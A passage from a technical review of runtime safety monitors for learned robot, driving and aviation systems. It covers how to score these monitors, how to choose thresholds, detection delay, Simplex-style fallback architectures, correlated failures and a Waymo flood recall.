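FIPER's alarms appear to come much earlier, but their scoring can be misleading. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a common rule that counts a failure as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of the failed run. Successful runs usually stop as soon as the robot finishes, whereas failed runs continue until a time limit. If successful runs take 10 to 20 seconds and failed ones last 60, a clock that raises an alarm after 21 seconds would have perfect accuracy without using any sensor.

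Li and colleagues tested such a clock using FIPER's own calibration and tests. Its balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of the five tasks. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%. They then ran 816 new simulated episodes with another policy, and changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

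A time limit is a legitimate monitor, but it cannot warn that a robot is about to drop something. Scores that reward early alarms partly correct for this, and on those scores the time limit was never significantly better than FIPER. Another check is to compare only runs that are still going at the same moment, where a time limit's balanced accuracy can be no higher than 50%. A quarter of the way through the maximum time, FIPER's was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data. MIND also outperformed a time limit. It raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, whereas a rule that raised one once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful runs took 49 to 158 steps.

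ReAP may be more exposed to this problem because its training labels for failed runs rise steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so a network could partly learn to recognise how long a run has lasted. Li and colleagues also measured how much camera images add to what a monitor can predict from the robot's position and movements. In 1,248 simulated runs of two tasks, the images raised the monitor's chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one by 0.35 percentage points, short of the two-point target they had set in advance.

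These monitors also become less reliable outside the conditions in which they were calibrated. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s method on a real robot with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. For one policy, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.41, averaged over a range of thresholds. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. For a second policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

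## Measuring whether a monitor reduces risk

Comparing a monitor with a trivial rule, such as always predicting failure, is only a first check. A monitor that beats the rule may still not make a system safer, because the usual score doesn't account for the threshold in use or how rare failures are.

### The area under the ROC curve

A monitor with a lower threshold detects more failures but raises more false alarms. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the share of failures detected against the share of correct outputs rejected, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

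A car's monitor runs at one threshold, usually one that gives few false alarms. Suppose monitor A scores half of all failures above every success, but the other half have the same score distribution as successes. Monitor B scores every failure above the lower-scoring half of successes, but failures have the same score distribution as the upper half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If engineers allow false alarms on 1% of successes, A detects 50.5% of failures and B detects 2%.

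*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises AUROC for neglecting the threshold and proposes a score that penalises poor separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *RAPT* (2026) introduces a monitor for humanoid robots and reports its detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per run. The monitor outperformed earlier methods by a larger margin on this measure than on AUROC.

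AUROC also doesn't change with how rare failures are, even though a larger share of alarms are false when failures are rarer. If a monitor detects 95% of failures and flags 5% of correct outputs, 95% of its alarms are right when half of all outputs are failures, but fewer than 2% are right when one output in 1,000 is a failure.

Salako and Muhammad mention precision–recall curves as a complement, because precision falls as failures become rarer. But a curve from a test set in which half the cases are failures shows little about how a monitor would perform on a road where one in 1,000 is. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for detecting early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that the area under either kind of curve does not show how many false alarms doctors would have to deal with.

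### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that describe a monitor at its actual threshold. In the simplest version, testers run the model $f$ on $n$ inputs with known correct answers $\Omega(x_i)$. The monitor's decision $m(x_i)$ is 1 if it rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it. Then

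$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq \Omega(x_i),\ m(x_i) = 1\},$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq \Omega(x_i),\ m(x_i) = 0\},$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = \Omega(x_i),\ m(x_i) = 1\}.$$

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each measured as a share of all inputs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor, and safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of outputs the monitor rejects.

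This version treats every error as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. The general version scores the safety of what happens after each output, so a monitor that makes a car brake hard in fast traffic can have a negative safety gain. To estimate such effects, testers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes, and count the accidents it prevents and the times it intervenes unnecessarily. In either version, the results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested.

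### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues used the simple version to evaluate monitors for the runway detector in the landing aid. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that runs fast enough for use in flight. They trained a pretrained version for 20 passes through 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and used another 1,458 images of five runways for validation. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway.

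They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one that was not there. A detection had to overlap the true runway with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 70%, a stricter limit than the usual 50%. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (Its reported recall of 78.1% would imply at least 21.9%, a small discrepancy.)

The three monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor checked the approach cone, the OOD monitor checked the image statistics, and the OMS monitor checked the detector's internal values.

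The table gives the main results. The columns for random rejection, accepted images and errors among them follow from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Gain from rejecting as many at random | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
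| OOD | 4.1% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard is about half of the original error rate, mostly because the detector was used less often. The monitors accepted only 59.2% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on $10.5/59.2 = 17.7\%$ of those.

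The three monitors together rejected $9.7 + 31.1 = 40.8\%$ of the images, for a safety gain of 9.7%. As a baseline, if the same number of images had been rejected at random, about 20.2% of them would have been errors, for a safety gain of $0.408 \times 0.202 = 8.2\%$.

Used alone on 2,212 images, the ODD monitor rejected about ten more errors than random rejection would have, and the OOD monitor rejected about five more. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. The OMS monitor rejected about 40 more, so it did detect signs of error.

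Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected another 13.1% of the images. About 17.6% of these were errors, the same share as among all the images that the other two monitors had accepted, so the OOD monitor did no better than rejecting those images at random.

A combined gain close to the sum of the monitors' separate gains is weak evidence that they detect different kinds of error, because monitors that reject images at random also tend to reject different images. Dario and colleagues conclude from such a result that the monitors complement each other. The combined gain of all three monitors is 76% of the sum of their separate gains. Three random monitors with the same rejection rates would have a combined gain of 8.6%, which is 85% of the sum of their separate gains.

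### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. This gave 15 altered copies of the test set. They left out the ODD monitor, which cannot detect such changes.

Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error but also discarded the 18.4% that the detector got right (the availability cost). This was sensible because the detector was so rarely right. Under the lightest noise, the detector was still right on 68.1% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of all the images, including almost every one the detector got right.

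The OMS monitor did worse than random rejection at all three noise levels. Under the heaviest noise it rejected 13.2% of the images, but the detector was wrong on only about a third of those. Noise that disrupts the detector may also disrupt the internal values the monitor relies on, so Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out abnormal images before they reach the monitor.

The OOD monitor thus mainly turns the detector off in some bad conditions, so its value depends on how often those conditions occur. If 10% of images had heavy noise and the rest were ordinary, its safety gain would be 11.9%, compared with 7.2% for random rejection. If only 1% had heavy noise, the figures would be 4.9% and 4.1%. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate on altered images is acceptable because such images are rare. But the rarer they are, the less the monitor helps, and it still rejects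 19% of ordinary images.

### Whether stronger monitors do better

Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their three categories and acknowledge that more complex methods exist, so their experiment is poor evidence of what the best monitors can do. They also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. A better OOD monitor would still miss errors on familiar images, so training a monitor on the detector's own mistakes is the more promising improvement.

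In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for a YOLOv8 detector of people in photographs. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Their monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It is trained so that the two sets of features match on safe images and differ on unsafe ones. They set its threshold so that it rejected 5% of safe images.

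| Monitor | People found in accepted ordinary photographs | People found in accepted unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None, or random rejection | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Network trained on the same labels, using only DINO | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, standard OOD monitors were again hardly better than random rejection, while KGFP cut the share of people missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. The 5% limit means KGFP could not have achieved this by accepting only a few easy images. However, Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images KGFP rejected in total, so its safety gain cannot be compared directly with those of the runway monitors.

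The unfamiliar pictures were cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. KGFP's AUROC on them was 80%, against 69% for nearest-neighbour distance, but its advantage almost disappeared at the threshold chosen on ordinary photographs. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, which contradicts its results. Bad weather, the category closest to driving, was less extreme. KGFP raised the share of people found in those scenes from 66.1% to 71.4%, so more than a quarter of the people in accepted images still went undetected.

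### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that detects more failures costs more availability, so the best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed failure costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_A$, the expected cost per input is

$$C_M \times \text{residual hazard} + C_A \times \text{availability cost}.$$

Suppose the pedestrian brake's network fails in 100 of 100,000 encounters, and engineers can choose between three thresholds.

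| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Total cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | – | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| High | 50 | 100 | 33% | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Medium | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Low | 95 | 5,000 | 2% | 5,500 | 10,000 |

The medium threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the low one is best if it is as bad as 1,000. Alarms can be worthwhile even if nearly all of them are false. The monitor should reject an output when the probability that the output is wrong exceeds $C_A/(C_A + C_M)$, which is about 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Most monitor scores are not calibrated probabilities, so engineers have to find the corresponding threshold from labelled tests.

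The best threshold also changes with the network. If retraining makes failures ten times rarer, the low threshold still gives about 5,000 false alarms but fewer than ten correct ones. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the high threshold then becomes the best choice. Engineers who keep the old threshold after improving the network may therefore get many false alarms that the few correct ones no longer justify.

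By the same calculation, using the OMS runway monitor is better than using no monitor if a missed error is at least 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. For all three monitors together, the threshold is 3.2 times. But engineers can also choose not to use the detector, which means rejecting every ordinary image. That does less expected harm than using any of these monitors once a missed error is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a landing, the ratio is plausibly far higher than that, so these monitors may not make the detector worth using.

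Engineers can also set separate limits on undetected failures and false alarms instead of weighting them against each other, as with misses and ghost braking. If at most one encounter in 10,000 may end in an undetected failure, only the low threshold in the example meets this limit, and engineers must then decide whether the car is still useful with a 5% false alarm rate.

Failures in real tests are often too rare to support a precise choice of monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested monitors on roughly 2,300 driving images. In about a dozen of them, a detector missed a stopped car ahead. A neural-network monitor caught most of these misses, but it rejected 77% of all images, and only about 0.6% of the rejected images contained such a miss. The share among all images was close to that, so the monitor was barely better than rejecting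 images at random.

Salvi and colleagues prefer their own rule-based monitor, which had an availability cost of only 3.2% but a safety gain of zero on the hazardous misses. There were too few misses to prove that the monitor is useless, but the result does not support the claim that it improves safety. The figures are also rough, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but here the total varies from 0.38% to 0.57%.

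*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning, using nine unsafe paths and 91 safe ones. Some versions flagged five or six of the unsafe paths and between 28 and 44 of the safe ones. Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. For a monitor that flags six of them, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 93%.

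### Detection delay

Counts of detected failures also ignore when an alarm comes. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a problem, such as snow beginning to fall, to the first alarm after it. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, choose the alarm rule that solves

$$\min_\tau\ \sup_{\tau^*}\ E_{\tau^*}\big[(\tau-\tau^*)^+ \mid \text{observations before } \tau^*\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\infty[\tau] \ge \gamma.$$

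Here $\tau^*$ is when the problem starts, $\tau$ is when the alarm comes, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first expression is the average delay for the worst possible starting time. $E_\infty[\tau]$ is the average time to a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and it must be at least $\gamma$.

Their monitor watches a model that predicts the paths of other vehicles. It measures how far each block of prediction errors departs from the usual pattern, subtracts an allowance $\zeta$, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

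$$W_k = \max(0,\ W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $W$ exceeds a threshold $b$. If $D_k - \zeta$ is usually negative but averages 0.5 after snow begins, the alarm comes after about six blocks with a threshold of 3 and after about 12 with a threshold of 6. Guo and Su give an upper bound on the delay that grows in proportion to $b$ and a lower bound on the time to a false alarm that grows exponentially with $b$. A modest increase in delay can therefore prevent many false alarms.

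On three sets of recorded traffic, the monitor's delay was 15% to 35% shorter than that of earlier methods with similar false-alarm rates. Some delay is unavoidable because nobody can measure the error of a predicted path until the other vehicle has moved.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step run, so the longest possible delay was 334 steps. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the runner-up, at 0.839, took 49.

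Much of that difference came from the thresholds. Mittag and colleagues set the slower detector's threshold at the highest score it gave on held-out normal data, while most of the others used a high percentile of normal scores. Engineers have to set thresholds that give equal false-alarm rates, as Guo and Su did, to compare the delays of the detectors themselves. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shorter delay for one detector even though its AUROC was not significantly different.

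The lander tests also show a problem seen in robot monitoring, where a detector can appear to catch faults because its scores rise over time. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when testers compared its scores before and after a fault began. But its scores also rose during normal flights. When testers compared faulty and normal flights at the same time step, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to guessing.

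An alarm reduces risk only if it leaves enough time for the fallback to work, so testers should count any later alarm as a missed failure. If a car's monitor eventually detects 90% of failures but only 60% early enough for the car to stop, its safety gain is 60% of the model's error rate, and the remaining 40% is residual hazard.

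## What the system does after an alarm

When a monitor rejects a network's output, something else has to control the vehicle, and its response must be safe even if the alarm is false. For example, the car with the pedestrian brake passes ten harmless objects an hour. Suppose the monitor gives a false alarm for one in 100 of them, the car always responds with full braking, and one such stop in 100 causes a serious crash. The car will then have a serious crash every 1,000 hours on average, while the tolerable rate is one every 100 million hours. A milder response is to slow from 15 to 10 metres per second until the alarm ends. The lower speed cuts the braking distance from 14 metres to about 6, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s².

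### The Simplex architecture

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the standard design for responding to an alarm to the *Simplex architecture*, which control engineers proposed in 1998. The system normally runs on an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify. A simple, verified controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which this backup cannot recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not have the same functions. For example, a delivery drone's backup controller does not have to make the delivery if it can land the drone safely.

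The switch has to come well before the accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the maximum deceleration, the car can still stop only if

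$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 125 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes while the car still has at least that much room.

Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance, as here, but this becomes intractable for systems with many variables. The onboard computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation and switch to it when it would soon stop working. The simulated manoeuvre has to end in a state that the system can safely maintain, such as standing still for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

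The US Air Force uses this design to protect pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and his instructor radioed him three times. The automatic ground-collision system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was a human, but the same guarantee holds for a neural network because the guarantee does not depend on how that controller works.

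Simplex depends on knowing the state of the system. If the only information about a pedestrian comes from the network being monitored, and the network misses the pedestrian, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Simplex protects well against bad control decisions, but protecting against missed detections also requires a second sensor or a monitor that can recognise perception errors.

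Two variants relax the original design. Traditionally, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that can return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. In simulations, such networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

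### Doer, checker and fallback

Self-driving cars often use a related arrangement of three parts. In the version that Salako and Muhammad describe, the *doer* is the ordinary driving software, which perceives the scene and proposes a path. The *checker* evaluates the doer's intermediate results and final proposal. A selector then accepts the proposal, rejects it, or switches to the *fallback*, which brings the car to a state of minimal risk.

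A doer and checker alone may be enough for a pedestrian brake, since a driver is still in control when the brake switches off. A driverless car on a motorway has to keep steering after its checker rejects a path, so it also needs a fallback. An industry working group, whose findings appear in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, judged designs with a doer, checker and fallback the most suitable for highly automated driving. These designs also make it easier to split an integrity level between parts, as ISO 26262 allows, but the parts must be sufficiently independent, which the group called a key challenge.

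*The Safety Shell* (2023) surveys methods for handling functional insufficiencies during driving and concludes that they cannot suitably increase safety without seriously reducing availability, which is how often the car can continue its journey. It proposes an architecture with several driving channels, so that the car can reject one without necessarily ending the trip.

### The aviation standard

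The standards body ASTM International has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, calls the unverified part the *complex function*. This can be a learned model, off-the-shelf software or even a human pilot. Four verified components surround it:

- an input manager, which checks the incoming data for errors and inconsistencies;
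- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour;
- one or more recovery functions, which can keep the aircraft safe;
- a switch, which passes on the output that the monitor selects.

Designers set bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. Crossing the threshold activates a recovery function. If the aircraft still crosses the bounds, the arrangement has failed. The gap between the threshold and the bounds has to be wide enough for the recovery to work, but a wider gap causes more false alarms. Designers should also prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

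The standard permits operation only where both detection and recovery work. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ demonstrably detects misbehaviour, and $D_{RF_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ demonstrably keeps the aircraft safe, the coverage is

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

Suppose a drone's monitor works only in daylight and its only recovery function is a parachute that needs 50 metres of height. The drone may then use its learned autopilot only in daylight and above 50 metres. To use the autopilot for landing, the designers have to add a recovery function that works below 50 metres.

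Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, say the surrounding components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. A learned autopilot whose failure could destroy the aircraft therefore needs a monitor with the highest level of assurance. This requirement suits monitors that check height or speed, but it is much harder to meet with a monitor that judges whether a camera image looks normal, because such monitors accept some wrong outputs in almost any conditions.

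ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. It warns designers not to use the architecture as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

### The timing condition

F3269 also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. An alarm is useful only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} < t_{\text{hazard}},$$

where $t_{\text{hazard}}$ is the time that remains before the accident if nothing changes.

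For a car approaching a standing pedestrian at distance $R$, the time remaining is $R/v$. The car travels $v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}})$ before it starts to brake and $v^2/2a$ while braking, and the sum has to be less than $R$. Dividing by $v$ gives

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + \frac{v}{2a} < \frac{R}{v}.$$

The manoeuvre counts as $v/2a$, half the car's stopping time, because a braking car covers half the distance it would have covered in that time at its initial speed $v$.

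A car travelling at 15 metres per second reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in two seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop, which it would cover in 0.94 seconds at its initial speed. This leaves 1.06 seconds for detection and decision. Suppose the monitor processes ten frames per second, and the car takes 0.3 seconds after the alarm to choose a response and build up brake pressure.

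| Situation | Detection and decision | Braking ($v/2a$) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, alarm after three frames | 0.6 s | 0.94 s | 1.54 s | Stops 7 metres short |
| Dry road, alarm after ten frames | 1.3 s | 0.94 s | 2.24 s | Hits the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s |
| Wet road (4 m/s²), alarm after three frames | 0.6 s | 1.88 s | 2.48 s | Hits the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s |

A monitor that waits for more frames gives fewer false alarms, but here the extra 0.7 seconds causes a collision. The wet road also causes a collision, even if the monitor doesn't wait longer. Engineers therefore have to set the permitted delay for the worst braking conditions in the ODD, or make the car drive more slowly on wet roads.

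### Stopping, degraded operation and human takeover

Stopping, the obvious fallback for a road vehicle, can be dangerous. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) notes that other drivers often rear-end some automated test cars, and that hard braking can cause such crashes. Even a car that stops gently may end up on a railway crossing or in a fast lane. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that no response is safe in every situation. A robot may fall if it halts while balancing, and may cause harm if it halts while carrying a load or touching a person.

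A system may have to choose its fallback using the same perception that has just failed. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, when staying stopped would have been safer. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact.

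*Degraded operation* keeps the system running with less speed or fewer functions. A car might slow down and increase its following distance, and an aircraft could stop using its camera and either follow a radio beam or abandon the approach. This avoids the dangers of a sudden stop and makes false alarms less disruptive. But it works only if the remaining functions are reliable without the rejected output, since a slow car can still hit a pedestrian it doesn't detect.

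A human can take over only with enough warning. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took between two and three seconds on average to take control from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study of non-urgent takeovers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured times from about two to 26 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds travels 40 metres, so they would hit the pedestrian in the braking example before touching the brake. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, the car would have to ask the driver to take over almost 800 metres ahead to give the slowest driver in the 2017 study enough time. It can give that much warning before its exit, but usually not before a sudden patch of fog.

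These figures measure when drivers resume control but not how well they then drive. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that operators need information and authority as well as time. The operator in the Tempe crash had the authority to brake, but the car gave her no alert. A human is therefore a reasonable fallback for slow or predictable problems, but for sudden ones the car needs an automatic response that keeps it safe until the human is ready.

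### When the model and the monitor fail together

Even a perfect fallback can't help if the monitor raises no alarm. The remaining risk depends on how often the model fails without the monitor detecting it. Multiplying the average failure rates of the model and the monitor gives this frequency only if the two fail independently.

Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard for both the model and the monitor, perhaps because of fog. Suppose also that the model's failures and the monitor's misses are independent within the hard encounters and within the rest.

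| Encounters | Share | Model fails | Monitor misses a failure | Both happen, as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| Other | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| **Overall** | 100% | 0.000995 | 0.00995 | 0.0002525 |

Multiplying the averages gives $0.000995 \times 0.00995 \approx 0.00001$, or about one undetected failure in 100,000 encounters. The true figure is about one in 4,000, roughly 25 times higher. The monitor's miss rate averaged over all encounters is 1%, but it misses 25% of actual failures because half of them occur in the hard encounters.

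The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, take from earlier research, is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the probabilities that parts A and B fail in a given encounter, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their averages. The covariance is positive if encounters that are hard for one part tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the covariance accounts for 96% of the joint failures. Experiments with ordinary software have also found that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently.

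If engineers can identify the hard encounters, the best remedy is to stop using the model in them. The rate of undetected failures in the remaining encounters is one in 400,000. Halving the monitor's miss rate everywhere would only reduce the overall rate to one in 8,000.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it is free of faults. The second is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

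For such a simple part, an assessor can estimate the probability $q_B$ that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. This is a property of the design and does not change from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand does not make it more likely. If the assessor assumes that a faulty second system fails whenever the first one does, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A\,q_B.$$

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is faulty, the bound is one in 100,000. This is the same number as the wrong answer in the fog example, but here the 1% is the chance that the simple system's design has a fault, not an average miss rate. If it does have a fault, the combination could fail once in 1,000 demands.

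The assessor also has to allow for causes that affect both systems, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest allowing one in 100,000 per demand for these causes, which would double the total in this example. The assessor's doubts about the two systems can also be linked. If the main system fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so think a fault in the second system more likely too. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat this dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a problem that the original argument leaves open.

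Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to monitors, and describe an incident in which the alarm had no effect. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer in charge of moving fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel-control computers had failed. This rule may have been meant to avoid false alarms.

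The argument helps little with most monitors of learned perception. Engineers already know that a monitor based on image statistics or internal features misses some failures, so $q_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than the model's own failure rate. A simple check that the car can stop within the distance measured by radar is a better candidate, provided engineers account separately for the radar's errors.

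### How retraining changes the monitor's value

The dependence also means that a monitor's measured performance may no longer hold after the model changes. Suppose retraining removes all the model's failures in the easy encounters of the fog example but raises its failure rate in the hard ones from 0.05 to 0.06. The model's overall failure rate falls by 40%, but undetected failures rise by 19%.

Terrosi and colleagues observed such a reversal in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions. Their monitor used a laser scanner that the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close to an obstacle. They drove each version through 2,400 scenarios with four levels of traffic, recorded the crashes, and replayed the runs with the monitor allowed to brake in the last two seconds. The table shows the results for two versions, averaged over the four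 traffic levels.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The fifth version was safer on its own but crashed more often with the monitor, because more of its remaining crashes were kinds the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the true rate.

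The evidence shows that the effect can happen, but not that it is common. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed every two or three kilometres, far more often than any car on public roads. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first, third and fourth at every traffic level, so further training did not generally make the car less safe. However, the replays left out any crashes that the monitor's braking might cause.

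The result limits one of the main advantages of these architectures, which is easier upgrades. ASTM lists them among the benefits of F3269, and Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. That is true if the proof covers every command a controller could give, as in the example of the car and the wall, but not if the monitor's effectiveness is a percentage measured with one version of a model. In that case, engineers have to test the model and monitor together after each retraining. If at most one encounter in a million may end in an undetected failure, each test takes 3 million encounters without such a failure.

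## Correcting the operating conditions after deployment

Testing before release covers only the conditions that engineers have thought of. When cars in service meet a condition they cannot handle, the operator can exclude it from the ODD, change the software, or both. Waymo did both in 2026, and its recall filings describe the steps. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Such a report counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update that requires no workshop visit.

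### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

Waymo changed the permitted operating conditions the same day. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The restriction applied to all 3,791 cars capable of driverless operation. Waymo decided on a recall four days later and filed it on 6 May.

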